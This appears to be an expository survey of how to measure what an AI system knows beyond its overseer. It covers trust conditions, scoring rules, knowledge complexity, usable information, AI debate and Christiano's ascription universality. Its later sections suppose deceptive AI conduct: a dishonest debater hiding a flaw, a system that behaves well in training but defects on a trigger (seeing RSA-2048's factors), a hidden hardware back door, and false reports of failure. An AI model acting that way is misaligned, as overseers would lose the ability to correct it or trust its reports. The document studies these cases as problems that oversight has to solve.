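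An overseer can also satisfy the condition by mistake. Suppose a system picks one of the table's two rows by tossing a coin, but the overseer believes that the table describes it correctly. They totally trust the system and expect to gain 1 by letting it choose between the bets, but it wins only half the time, so their average gain is 0. Anything that persuades an overseer that a system tracks the truth can produce total trust, even if the system doesn't track it. An overseer who wrongly suspects a well-informed system of guessing makes the opposite mistake and turns down good advice.

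### From a yes or no to an amount

Total trust either holds or fails, so it can't show how large a lead is. Expected accuracy can. A scoring rule gives a forecaster a penalty that depends on their credence and on what happened. It is strictly proper if everyone expects the lowest penalty from reporting the credence they really have. Log loss is one such rule. Another is the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the credence and the truth:

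penalty = (1 − p)² if the statement is true, p² if it is false

Someone whose credence is 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.21 if they report 0.7, and more if they report anything else.

Each overseer can compare their own expected penalty with the one they expect for the system in the table:

| Overseer's credence in a | Own expected penalty | System's expected penalty | System's expected lead |
|---|---|---|---|
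| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.225 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0103 | −0.0004 |

The first overseer expects the system to remove nine tenths of their penalty, while the second expects it to be very slightly less accurate than they are.

Such a number can be read in terms of betting losses. In the bet on rain at price x, suppose that every price from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If it rains, someone with credence p has wrongly declined the bet at every price above p, and their average loss is (1 − p)²/2. If it stays dry, they have wrongly accepted it at every price below p, for an average loss of p²/2. Both losses are half the Brier penalty. Other proper rules correspond to other mixtures of prices. Log loss, for example, gives the most weight to prices near 0 and 1, so it penalizes confident mistakes especially heavily.

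Choosing a scoring rule amounts to choosing which decisions count and how much. Dorst and colleagues prove that an overseer totally trusts an expert exactly when the overseer expects the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as the overseer's own under every strictly proper scoring rule. This result requires the rules to cover estimates of all quantities, not only probabilities.

Scoring better than the overseer under one scoring rule is a weaker condition than deserving the overseer's deference. Dorst and colleagues give a case with three possibilities, which could be the causes of a server failure. The overseer's credences are 40% for hardware, 10% for software and 50% for a power cut. If the cause is hardware or software, the expert's credences are 90% for hardware and 10% for software. If the cause is a power cut, the expert has the same credences as the overseer.

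The overseer expects the expert's Brier score to be at least as good as their own for every statement about the cause. But on learning that the expert is 90% confident of a hardware fault, the overseer should be only 80% confident of one. At a price of 0.85, the expert would accept a bet on hardware whenever the cause was hardware or software. The overseer's expected return from this is 0.4 × 0.15 − 0.1 × 0.85 = −0.025, so they should decline to delegate the bet, however good the expert's average score is.

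These leads are expected values based on the overseer's own beliefs, so they can be wrong if those beliefs are. Once outcomes are known, the overseer can score both parties against them, and a system that had been tossing a coin would soon score badly.

Scoring credences as probabilities also brings back the assumption of logical omniscience, because an overseer whose credences obey the laws of probability is certain of every logical truth. Such an overseer would have no reason to defer to a system whose only advantage was that it reasoned better from the same evidence.

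## When both have the same evidence but one can compute more

If an overseer and an AI system both have the number 2021, they have the same evidence about its prime factors. The factors are 43 and 47 in every possible world, so epistemic logic treats both as already knowing them. Likewise, in Shannon's information theory, nobody who has the number is uncertain about its prime factors, because the number determines them, so hearing them conveys 0 bits.

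This idealisation does little harm for 2021. A person can find the factors by trying at most fourteen primes, or by noticing that 2021 is 45² − 2², or (45 − 2) × (45 + 2). But a 600-digit number with two 300-digit prime factors has up to 10³⁰⁰ possible divisors to try. The fastest known methods for ordinary computers are much faster than trying them all but still too slow to be practical, and RSA encryption depends on this. Multiplying the two factors by the school method takes only about 90,000 single-digit multiplications.

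Someone who learns the factors of the 600-digit number can do things they couldn't do with the number alone. *Quantifying Knowledge Complexity* (Goldreich and Petrank, 1997) gives the example of extracting square roots modulo the number, which means finding a number whose square leaves a given remainder when divided by the 600-digit number. An overseer who has the source code of a compromised library but can't spot the malicious lines is in much the same position as someone who has the number but not its factors.

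Scott Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, discusses a related example from Stalnaker. Most people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591 but would struggle to find the prime factors of 1591, although the two answers have the same content. Aaronson suggests that knowing something often means having a method that answers a whole family of questions in a reasonable time, as with knowing Spanish or the rules of bridge. A person can have such a method for multiplying but not for factoring.

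This idea allows an agent to draw every consequence of its methods without becoming omniscient. In 1965 Alan Cobham listed some basic functions, such as addition and multiplication, and some ways of combining efficient functions into new ones. His list generates exactly the functions computable in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. If factoring takes longer than that, as cryptographers assume, an agent could know how to do everything on Cobham's list and still be unable to factor large numbers.

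### Counting what a procedure can answer

Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi introduced algorithmic knowledge in 1994. In the version that *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* describes, an agent has an algorithm A that returns "Yes", "No" or "?" for any statement φ, and

the agent knows φ exactly when A(φ) = "Yes".

An overseer's procedure can return "Yes" for "43 × 37 = 1591" and "?" for a question about the factors of 1591. It can also return "?" for "this library is compromised" when the system's procedure returns "Yes" given the same code.

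On its own, this definition would let an agent know falsehoods, because an algorithm could answer "Yes" to everything. Logicians therefore pay special attention to sound algorithms, which answer "Yes" only if φ is true in every world the agent can't rule out, and "No" only if φ is false in at least one of them. If two parties have the same evidence and use sound algorithms, the statements they can know come from the same set, but one algorithm may identify more of them than the other.

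*Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* points out that the logic treats "No" and "?" alike, since the agent lacks algorithmic knowledge in both cases. An overseer should distinguish them, because a sound "No" means that the evidence doesn't establish φ, so no further reasoning from the same evidence could show that φ is true. After a "?", the evidence may already establish φ, and the overseer may need only more time or a better method.

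The definition puts very few limits on how an agent reasons. For example, an algorithm could return "Yes" for "the logic is sound and the library is clean" but "?" for "the library is clean". According to *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge*, algorithmic knowledge has no nontrivial logical properties unless the algorithms are restricted. The paper considers algorithms that apply a fixed set of deduction rules, including some sets that allow fast reasoning.

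Moses had proposed a different approach in 1988. *Modeling Adversaries in a Logic for Security Protocol Analysis* describes it as a test of whether any algorithm in a certain class, such as the polynomial-time algorithms, could compute the knowledge, without specifying which one. The test works poorly for a single question, because a program that prints the right answer is always fast. It is more useful for a family of questions of growing size, such as factoring any number, where no program can store all the answers.

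### Counting what an exchange makes possible

Cryptographers have a way to measure what one party gains from another by computation. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea of knowledge complexity, and Goldreich and Petrank later compared several ways to define it. In their examples, Bob can run only polynomial-time computations, which may use random choices, while Alice has no computational limits. Alice gives Bob at most k bits of knowledge if

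whatever Bob can compute efficiently by interacting with Alice, he could also compute efficiently by interacting with some other machine that sends him at most k bits.

This differs from Shannon information in both directions:

| What Alice sends | Shannon information for Bob | Knowledge complexity |
|---|---|---|
| n random bits | n bits | 0 |
| The digit 1, repeated n times | 0 | 0 |
| The prime factors of a large number Bob already has | 0 | Appears to grow with the length of the factors |

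The random bits add nothing to the knowledge complexity because Bob could have tossed coins himself. Knowledge complexity is never greater than the number of bits Alice sends. For the 600-digit number it is at most about 1,000 bits, because Alice can send one of the two factors in that many bits and Bob can find the other by division.

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff found their first definition inadequate and dropped it. It measured how closely Bob could imitate the conversation without Alice's help. Suppose Alice tosses a coin and, if it lands heads, shows Bob a route that visits every point in a network exactly once. If it lands tails, she sends nothing. Bob can imitate her silence, which occurs half the time, so the definition credited her with conveying at most one bit of knowledge, even though such a route can be extremely hard to find.

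Another version lets Bob imitate the conversation without help but requires only a fraction of his attempts to be good. If that fraction is 1 in 2^k, Alice's contribution is k bits. Goldreich and Petrank prove that this measure is always within four bits of a version of the main definition in which the imitation may fail half the time. They object to a third measure, the length of the shortest fixed hint that would let Bob imitate the conversation alone, because they can construct a case where Alice sends one bit but no hint of polynomial length could replace it. Goldreich (2003) notes that all the measures agree on when Alice's contribution is zero.

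The main limitation for oversight is that knowledge complexity measures what Alice passes on, not what she has. A system that sends its overseer only what the overseer could have computed scores zero, however much it knows. Small disclosures can also add up. In one of Goldreich and Petrank's examples, Alice reveals one binary digit of a square root each time Bob asks. Each answer gives him at most one bit of knowledge, but once he has as many answers as the original number has binary digits, he can factor that number.

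### Information that a limited predictor can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, limit the ways in which a party can turn data into predictions. They call the set of prediction rules available to the party a predictive family, V. A rule f takes data x and gives each possible answer y a probability f[x](y). The party's remaining uncertainty about Y is the lowest expected log loss that any of its rules can achieve:

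H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f[x](y)]

The usable information, or V-information, is the improvement that the data allow over H_V(Y), the lowest expected loss without them:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

The family of prediction rules must include the option of ignoring the data. If it contains every possible rule, V-information equals ordinary mutual information, which is the value of the data for forecasting under log loss.

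In the earlier example, X is a pair of random bits and Y is whether they differ. X provides one bit of information about Y if V contains every possible rule, but none if V contains only rules that look at a single bit. If we replace the first bit with a 1 when the two differ and a 0 when they match, the same single-bit rules are enough to predict Y exactly, so the usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit without any new data.

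Processing data can increase its usable information about something else, but never its Shannon mutual information. Xu and colleagues use encryption to explain why the two should differ. An encrypted message and its decrypted text contain the same Shannon information, but people can use only the decrypted text. They describe computation as creating usable information, while *Data Checklist* (2024) describes processing as making existing information more usable without creating any. The difference is mostly in wording. Under either description, a system's explanation of a library's code can help an overseer who already has all the code.

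The same restriction also corrects the measure of how much information is worth in a decision. If v(S) is calculated using only rules that a party can carry out, the library's source code is worth the full 4.95 units per patch to a system that can find malicious lines in it, and nothing to an overseer who can't.

V-information is a poor way to rank two parties, though. Suppose Y is a fair coin toss, X reveals the result, and one party can only state a probability of 99% or 1%. Without X, this party's expected loss is 3.33 bits because it is overconfident, and with X the loss is 0.01 bits. Its V-information is therefore about 3.3 bits, compared with 1 bit for a party that can state any probability. Comparing the uncertainty that remains after both have seen the data, H_V(Y | X), is better because Xu and colleagues prove that adding rules to a family never increases it.

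"A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints" also proves that, if the family of predictors is not too complex, V-information can be estimated from samples with an error that typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples. This is an advantage over Shannon information, which is hard to estimate for complicated data. But the samples must include the true answers, which overseers often lack.

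### Structure and noise for a limited observer

V-information is about a particular question. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure of what a limited observer can learn from data without choosing a question first. They consider every program P that can give probabilities for the data within a time limit T, and pick the one that minimises

(length of P in bits) + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

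The length of the best program is the data's epiplexity, which measures the structure the observer can extract. The other term, the time-bounded entropy, measures what still looks random to that observer. Both can change with T.

A pseudorandom generator turns a short random seed into a much longer string that contains no more Shannon information than the seed. But an observer limited to polynomial time can't distinguish the string from a truly random one, so for that observer nearly every bit counts as random, and the string's epiplexity is close to zero.

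Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that switch on or off according to a fixed rule about each cell and its two neighbours. They ran three rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. The models quickly learned the first rule, which produced little structure or randomness. They made no progress on the second, which produced a lot of apparent randomness and almost no learnable structure. They kept improving on the third with more computation, and its data had high epiplexity. All three rules are equally short, and an observer with enough computing power could run any of them.

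The order of the data also matters to a limited observer. Someone who reads two large primes can predict their product, but to someone who reads the product first, the primes still look random. Shannon information is the same in both orders. Finzi and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained models on chess games. Models that saw the final position before the moves had a harder prediction task but extracted more structure than models that saw the moves first.

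Epiplexity therefore makes a distinction that an overseer needs, between data in which only the system has found structure and data that are random to both, from which neither can learn anything. In the first case, more computation or a better method might let the overseer find the same structure.

But higher epiplexity for one party doesn't mean that party knows more. An observer with enough time to run a cellular automaton needs only the short rule, while a weaker observer may need a long list of the patterns that the rule tends to produce. Only the sum of the two terms is certain not to rise as T increases. The measure also doesn't depend on whether the structure is relevant to a decision.

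Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from the record of a neural network's training. A rough estimate is the area between the curve of the network's prediction errors and their final level, since this area is large if the network keeps learning for a long time. A more rigorous method takes two to ten times as long and usually gives a figure several times smaller, although the two methods tend to rank datasets similarly.

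### Equal knowledge and equal compute

A system may find a malicious line because it has read about similar attacks, because it makes better use of what it has read, or because it spends longer looking. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) proposes a comparison that isolates the second cause. Two systems get the same computing budget and equivalent accessible knowledge, which is everything relevant that they can consult without running experiments or gaining new permissions. Each proposes a ranked list of hypotheses, and an agreed test accepts or rejects each one. A system's score is the share of its hypotheses that pass, with more weight on those it ranked higher. The system with the higher expected score over many tasks counts as more intelligent in that domain.

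An overseer could use this comparison to find out how to close a gap. Suppose a system is better than a team of engineers at listing the likely places for malicious code. If the lead disappears when the team gets the same documents on past attacks, the system was ahead because it knew more. If the lead disappears when both have the same computation, the system was ahead because it searched for longer. Any lead that remains with both controls in place comes from better use of the same resources. To measure how far ahead the system is in practice, an overseer has to compare the two without these controls, since a deployed system keeps its extra reading and computation.

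Luuk also uses a simple model to calculate how much an agent can speed up discovery by making better use of the same evidence. An agent with intelligence β picks the best available hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks one at random. If a share r of the hypotheses are productive, its chance of picking a productive one is β + (1 − β)r. An agent with β = 0.9 finds a productive hypothesis 1.7 times as fast as one with β = 0.1 when half of them are productive, and 4.8 times as fast when a tenth are. The ratio never exceeds 9, however rare productive hypotheses are.

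This limit follows from how the model defines intelligence. The weaker agent picks the best hypothesis one time in ten, even if that hypothesis is hidden among a trillion useless ones. By contrast, someone who has no good method for factoring a 600-digit number succeeds far less often than one attempt in ten, so the advantage of having a good method can be far greater than nine to one.

It is also hard to give two parties equivalent knowledge when one of them is a trained network. Engineers can control which documents the network consults, but they can't give a person what it learned in training, which is stored in its weights.

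### How a weak judge can check a stronger party

An overseer who can't factor a large number can still check proposed factors by multiplying them. Many problems have this form, including Sudoku puzzles and the search for a proof of a given length. For these problems, the overseer can check a much more capable system's answer instead of taking it on trust.

Interaction extends this to claims that have no short proof. Suppose a taster claims that two wines taste different, and the person pouring them can't tell them apart. She can toss a coin to choose one, pour it out of sight, and ask the taster which it is. A taster who is guessing has about one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row. Computer scientists call this an interactive proof, in which a powerful prover can convince a limited verifier of true claims but will almost always fail with false ones. The pourer becomes convinced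 that the wines differ, but she still can't tell them apart. She already knew every correct answer, so the knowledge complexity of the exchange is zero.

AI debate applies this approach to questions that depend on human judgement. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed that two AI systems argue over an answer by breaking it into smaller claims until a person can judge one directly. They proved that a limited judge could in principle decide very hard problems this way. But their proof assumed that the debaters have unlimited computing power. If they don't, a dishonest debater can exploit the difficulty of factoring large numbers.

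Suppose a debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Fast tests show that the number is not prime, so both debaters know the claim is false. The dishonest debater divides the range of possible factors into intervals and claims of each one that it contains no factor. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't find out which without factoring the number. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

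Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that the honest debater doesn't have to find the flaw. Each round has four steps:

1. The prover breaks the current claim into a few smaller ones.
2. The estimator gives probabilities that the smaller claims are true.
3. The prover earns a reward if these probabilities don't fit the estimator's earlier probability for the larger claim and the prover predicted the direction of the error.
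4. The prover chooses one of the smaller claims for the next round.

In the last round, the protocol compares the estimator's probability with a human judgement. If one of ten intervals contains a factor and neither side knows which, the estimator can give a 90% probability to each claim that a particular interval contains no factor. The prover will usually pick a true claim, where the estimate is off by only 0.1, and so gains little.

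The paper proves that an honest prover can get a positive expected payoff against any estimator if it can answer every smaller question correctly and its argument is stable. It also proves that, for any dishonest prover, some estimator keeps the prover's payoff low on average while using only moderately more computation than the prover. Only the first result requires a stable argument, so the protocol may reject true claims but does not systematically reward false ones.

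An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that ρ is 4 for the conclusion that most studies support the drug. For a proof with 100 necessary steps, ρ is 100, because if each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, there could always be exactly one wrong step. The honest prover's guaranteed payoff is 1/ρ^(d+1) for an argument with d levels. With three levels, this is 1/256 when ρ is 4 but one in 100 million when ρ is 100, which is a very weak training signal.

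The guarantees also assume that the human judges the smallest claims correctly, and they hold on average, not for every question. The computation the estimator needs grows exponentially with the number of smaller claims in each round. To prove that a suitable estimator exists, the paper constructs one using the true answers. Nobody can run that construction, so training would have to find a suitable estimator some other way. In an earlier version of the paper, the definition of stability led to an error in the main theorem, which the current version corrects.

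Checking can remove the danger of relying on a particular answer without removing the system's informational advantage. An overseer who has verified one factorisation still can't factor the next number. If the system offers a patch with a valid proof that it is safe, the overseer can release it but can't tell whether the system knew of a better one. A claim that the system found no answer is harder still to check. A system that has factored a number can report that it failed, and the overseer then has no factors to multiply to test the report.

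### Which procedures a person has

All of these measures depend on a choice of algorithm, time limit or family of prediction rules, and nobody has specified the right choice for a human being.

Polynomial time is too generous a limit on what people can compute. It includes methods that need n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps for an input of length n, which no person could finish. Aaronson doubts that people can efficiently solve even all the problems that have practical polynomial-time methods. Someone could work through such a method with pencil and paper, but he asks why pencil and paper should count as part of human ability if a computer does not.

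Another problem with using a simple computer model in place of the person is that people may be worse than the model at some things and better at others. Aaronson gives the example of showing that 1,001 pigeons can't fit into 1,000 holes with at most one in each. A person sees this at once, but when he wrote in 2011, standard programs for solving logic problems would try one arrangement after another for an exponential number of steps. The result that a larger family of rules never leaves more uncertainty applies only when one family contains the other. If people and systems each have methods that the other lacks, either can be left with less uncertainty, depending on the question.

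The objection is serious for a single figure of how much more a system can work out than a human can, because that figure would mostly reflect the assumptions about the human. It is less serious for a particular task, where the overseer is a particular team with certain tools and a certain amount of time. Researchers can give this team and the system the same code and measure how well each predicts which libraries are compromised.

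The team can do at least as well as it did, so its remaining uncertainty is at most the measured amount. The same people might do better with another day or a better explanation, so an observed gap may overstate how much they could not have worked out. The only way to find out is to give them more help and test them again.

Prover-estimator debate partly avoids the problem because it compares the estimator's computation with the prover's and needs no description of what people can compute in general. But it still assumes that people judge the smallest claims correctly, an assumption about human abilities that we can't check with complexity theory.

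## Being better informed than any computation

An overseer has to know what the system it is judging knows, even if that system reasons in ways nobody described in advance. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tries to define an overseer that could do this. His overseer is a question-answering system, such as a team of people with AI assistance, that must be better informed than any computation up to some level of complexity. A computation can be anything from a chess program to the whole training of a neural network.

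Christiano calls the property "ascription universality" because it concerns the beliefs people could ascribe to a computation. He chose an awkward name partly to mark the definition as preliminary.

### Comparing beliefs instead of knowledge

Christiano writes that he has no idea how to define knowledge or justified belief, so he compares what two parties believe rather than what they know. He treats a set of beliefs as a table that gives an expectation for every quantity. For example, the belief that a library is probably clean becomes an expectation of 0.01 for a quantity that is 1 if the library is compromised and 0 if it is clean.

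He can't require the better informed party to be more accurate about every quantity, because learning a truth can make some beliefs less accurate, as in the example of the maintainer's holiday login. This is almost unavoidable, because learning a truth F raises the probability of any narrower claim that implies F from p to p/P(F), and some of those claims are false unless F settles the whole matter. For example, if a die has landed on 2, learning that the number is even raises the probability one assigns to 4 and 6 as well as to 2.

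### The dominance condition

Christiano therefore compares the two sets of beliefs from a third viewpoint. Let E stand for the expectations of whoever makes the comparison, E₁ for the overseer's and E₂ for the system's. E₁ dominates E₂ from the viewpoint E if, for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ,

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

- X is any quantity that has an upper and a lower limit.
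- Φ(E₁, E₂) is a piece of information about the two sets of beliefs, such as "the system's estimate of X is above 0.5".
- The left side is what E expects X to be after learning Φ.
- E₁[X] is the overseer's estimate of X. E may not know this estimate, so the right side is what E expects it to be after learning Φ.

In the patch example, let X be 1 if the library is compromised, which has a probability of 1%, and 0 if it is clean. The system knows which, while the overseer's estimate is always 0.01. Someone who knows all this, but not the state of the library, would compare them as follows:

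| What E learns | Expected value of X | Expected estimate by the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| The system's estimate is above 0.5 | 1 | 0.01 |
| The system's estimate is below 0.5 | 0 | 0.01 |

The overseer is right on average, so the two sides agree in the first row. They disagree in the other rows, so the overseer does not dominate the system. If the overseer had its own perfect inspection, the last column would match the middle one. Dominance therefore means that, according to E, the overseer's beliefs already include everything useful in the system's beliefs.

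Φ can also be about the overseer. If E learns that the overseer's estimate is close to 0.8, then E must expect X to be close to 0.8. This requirement is nearly the reflection principle, so dominance is stricter than total trust. An expert who is unsure of its own credences can fail to satisfy dominance.

Christiano uses "nice" to mean roughly that Φ is simple to define and that a finite number of sufficiently precise entries in the two tables can confirm it. "The system's estimate is between 0.79 and 0.81" qualifies, but "the system's estimate is exactly 0.8" does not. A further difficulty arises if X depends on the beliefs themselves. Suppose X is 1 if the overseer's estimate of X is below one half, and 0 otherwise. Any estimate the overseer gives is then wrong. If X is instead 1 minus the overseer's estimate, so that it changes smoothly, an estimate of 0.5 is correct. Christiano thinks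 that at least some continuity requirement of this kind is needed to avoid such paradoxes, but he isn't sure that the condition is exactly right.

Dominance also depends on how each party arrives at its beliefs. Two computations might give the same answer, one after a lot of work and the other because a programmer hard-coded a lucky guess. Someone who knew how they worked, but not the answer, could trust only the first.

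### What a computation believes

The way to find out what the overseer believes is to ask it. If it answers that there are probably infinitely many twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by 2), that is its belief. Christiano concedes that this method would fail for someone who speaks only Spanish or who answers dishonestly. This matters less for an overseer, because its knowledge is useful only if it appears in its answers.

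The system may not reveal its beliefs so readily, so Christiano allows many ways to ascribe beliefs to it:

- Put questions to it in some encoding, and either accept its answers or work out which beliefs would explain them.
- Treat it as pursuing a goal. If a chess program is trying to win, its moves may suggest a belief that a certain line of play favours black.
- Look at what its output depends on. If a program outputs 1 for the number 113,327, and would have output 0 if that number had been composite, one can say it knows that the number is prime.
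- Ascribe beliefs to one part of it, or to its behaviour under certain conditions. A system that answers differently in Spanish and English could have two sets of beliefs.

The obvious difficulty with the third method is that 113,327 is prime in every possible world, so it is unclear what the program "would have" done if it weren't. Christiano doesn't know whether anyone can make the idea precise.

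These methods can give conflicting results. A chess program may have one set of beliefs if it is trying to win and another if it is trying to play like a human. Christiano requires the overseer to dominate the beliefs that each reasonable procedure would ascribe, rather than trying to pick the right set. The procedures only define the standard, so nobody would need to carry them out.

A procedure for ascribing beliefs to a computation is reasonable, roughly, if it doesn't itself do the difficult reasoning needed to reach those beliefs. For example, a program that answers "Yes" to every question will answer "Yes" when asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, although mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove it. The program does no mathematics, so a procedure that credited it with believing the theorem would be supplying the mathematics itself.

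Ascribing silly beliefs to a computation does little harm. One could say that an addition program has beliefs about what pleases God, but nobody has a reason to expect those beliefs to be accurate. Learning them would not change E's expectations, so the overseer can ignore them. According to Christiano, a computation is hard to dominate only if it does work that makes its beliefs accurate.

### An overseer only slightly more powerful than the system

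No fixed overseer can dominate every computation, because some computations will always be more sophisticated. Christiano therefore defines a family of overseers, A[C], each with resources that depend on the computation C it must match. The family is ascription universal from the viewpoint E if, for every C, the beliefs of A[C] dominate those that any reasonable procedure ascribes to C.

Christiano wants A[C] to be only slightly more powerful than C. He compares this to a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any other computer's programs with only a modest loss of speed. One possible overseer is HCH, an imagined setup where a person answers questions with the help of assistants, each of whom is a copy of that person with assistants of their own. Christiano hopes that, for some constant k, an idealised HCH with a budget of kn would dominate one with a budget of n. The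 size of k matters if overseers are to oversee one another. If k were 2, an overseer ten levels up would need 1,024 times the original budget.

In the idealised cases, A[C] depends only on how complex C is, and the overseer can optimise perfectly, for example by using debaters who always find the best argument. In practical cases, the overseer can also use C as a hint. For example, if C is the training of a neural network, A[C] could be a debate between systems that share the network's weights and activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) throughout training.

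Christiano doesn't expect a practical overseer to be universal unless its idealised counterpart is. He also thinks none of the overseers he suggests is plausibly universal without additional mechanisms. Ascription universality is therefore a goal for designers, and nobody has shown that an overseer meets it.

### Beliefs that nobody wrote down

Machine learning can produce beliefs that no programmer put into a system. Christiano's main example is the search for a simple program that labels images well. The program it finds may respond to a curve that is common in pictures of dogs. When the program labels a new image as a dog, one could ascribe to it the belief that the image contains this curve. An outsider has reason to expect that belief to be accurate because the program labeled the training images well. The overseer therefore can't dismiss the program as opaque and has to understand everything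 its methods imply about the new image.

The difficulty of this depends on what the search finds. The program might make deductions from a few axioms, such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". An overseer with the training data can follow the deductions, check how well they predict the known answers, and use Bayes' theorem to update its credence in the axioms.

Suppose the overseer gives the axioms a prior of 1 in 1,000, and each of twenty correct yes-or-no answers has a probability of 90% under the axioms and 50% under guessing. The twenty answers multiply the odds on the axioms by 1.8²⁰, or about 127,000, which raises the overseer's credence in them to about 99%. The overseer can then apply the axioms to new questions and reach the same conclusions as the program. The low prior matters because in a search through a million programs that merely guessed, about one would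 get all twenty answers right.

A program that simulates the physical world is harder to match. Suppose it models, atom by atom, a room with Alice and Bob in it. The program represents only atoms, but one could ascribe to it many beliefs about Alice and Bob. To have the same beliefs, the overseer needs what Christiano calls a bridging hypothesis, which relates arrangements of atoms to people and what they do. The overseer can test such a hypothesis by checking whether it explains facts the overseer already knows about people. Christiano hopes that finding a bridging hypothesis is not much harder than finding the simulation.

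The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* describes a small version of this problem. The game of life is a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules, and a glider is a shape that travels across the grid. In the example, scientists have a model that correctly reproduces a surprisingly common pattern in the readings of two sensors, A and B. Gliders travelling from A to B cause the pattern. The paper proposes finding where the model represents gliders by searching for an argument that explains why the model produces this pattern so often. This approach starts from a pattern in the model's own output, whereas Christiano's overseer matches a model's contents with known facts about the world.

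Christiano's strangest case is a program that forecasts the stock market by filling in a large table of numbers. Among all the tables that satisfy certain constraints, it finds the one that maximises a particular mathematical quantity, then outputs one entry. The program doesn't include a description of what the entries mean. But the constraints make sense if every row and column stands for a statement, and each entry is the probability that two statements are both true. For example, if statements i and j together imply k, then the entry for i and j can't be larger than the entry for i and k. On this reading, the table contains beliefs about many things besides the stock market.

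An overseer could learn only that the program forecasts well, but it would then miss all the other beliefs. Christiano hopes that a good Bayesian reasoner would find the intended reading because it is the simplest explanation. If the world tends to resemble the table the program selects, that explains both why the constraints make sense and why the forecasts succeed, which would otherwise need separate explanations. He calls the discussion speculative and has no formal account of Bayesian reasoning that would apply to it.

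People also trust some methods before testing them much, as programmers do when they understand why their code should work. If a process f designs another process g, an overseer that dominates f's beliefs will understand why f expects g to work, and can use that understanding to dominate g as well. Christiano is fairly optimistic about such cases and worries more about opaque programs that simply work.

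### From universality to a safe reward

As Garber and colleagues point out, earlier theory on whether an AI would let people switch it off assumed that humans know everything the AI knows. Ascription universality is one way to state what such an assumption requires. Christiano uses it to argue that rewards from the right overseer would lead a system to choose well. The argument has four premises:

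1. Every action a has a true value U(a), which lies within fixed limits.
2. The overseer's reward for an action is its honest expectation of that value, E₁[U(a)].
3. The system picks whichever available action has the highest reward.
4. From the viewpoint E, the overseer's beliefs dominate the system's.

Suppose the system picks a₁ over a₂, and that a₁ has the strictly higher reward. Let X be the difference in true value, U(a₁) − U(a₂). By the second premise, the overseer's expectation of X is above zero. Let Φ be this fact, together with anything else that E might learn about the system's beliefs. Then, by the fourth premise,

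E[X | Φ] = E[E₁[X] | Φ] > 0

So E also expects a₁ to be the better action, and learning more about what the system believes would not reverse this.

The plagiarised novel shows why the fourth premise is necessary. The overseer expected the copied book to be worth 2.85 more than the system's own draft. But someone who learned that the system knew which manuscript was the copy would expect a difference of 0 − 6 = −6. The two sides of the equation are not equal, so this overseer does not dominate the system. An overseer that dominated the system would also know about the copying and would give the draft the higher reward.

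jessicat gives a similar argument for a reward that is an efficient estimate of an action's true value relative to the agent. In that version, the action with the highest reward is best from the agent's own perspective. In Christiano's, it is best from the viewpoint of whoever compares the agent with its overseer.

The argument requires the system to go on choosing actions as it did in training, though not to share anyone's goals. Christiano considers a system that behaves well until it sees that someone has factored RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. Such a system would get high rewards throughout training but could do anything once it saw the factors. An overseer who knew everything the system knew during training could still miss this, because the system may have no belief yet about what it will do later. Christiano would therefore add a search for situations in which the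 system would misbehave, including some that the searcher can describe but not create, such as the system seeing the factors of RSA-2048.

The conclusion is also only an expectation. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, asked whether "expect" meant a probability above one half. Christiano replied that he meant something stronger: if the system is planning something that the overseer can't detect, the existence of the plan is no evidence that anything bad will happen. For example, if the system designs a computer with a back door that would work, an overseer that dominates the system also knows about the back door. The system may still succeed by luck if it relies on an assumption that the overseer considers silly but that turns out to be true.

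Luck matters more when somebody selects among many computations. If each of a million computations had a 1 in 100,000 chance of fooling the overseer, about ten would succeed, and a selection process might pick one of them. Christiano addresses this by treating the entire process, including the selection, as the computation that the overseer must dominate.

### Dependence on the viewpoint

Like total trust, the condition can hold because of a mistaken belief. If the person making the comparison wrongly believes that the system in the patch example only guesses about libraries, learning the system's estimate changes nothing, so both sides of the equation are 0.01 in every row of the earlier table. The ignorant overseer therefore passes the test on the library question against a system that knows the answer.

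Christiano accepts that his condition is about what people believe. He argues that people work on AI safety because they expect something bad to happen, so a technique that removes their reason for expecting it deals with the problem that motivated them. This is a fair reply if people's beliefs are well founded, but it doesn't help people who are wrongly confident.

A viewpoint can also include too much. If E knows a fact that the overseer doesn't, the equation fails for quantities that depend on that fact. A commenter gave the example of a random number that the person with viewpoint E has just thought of. The commenter suggested a weaker condition, which requires only that nothing else about the two sets of beliefs is informative once E knows the overseer's estimate:

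E[X | E₁[X]] = E[X | E₁[X], Φ(E₁, E₂)]

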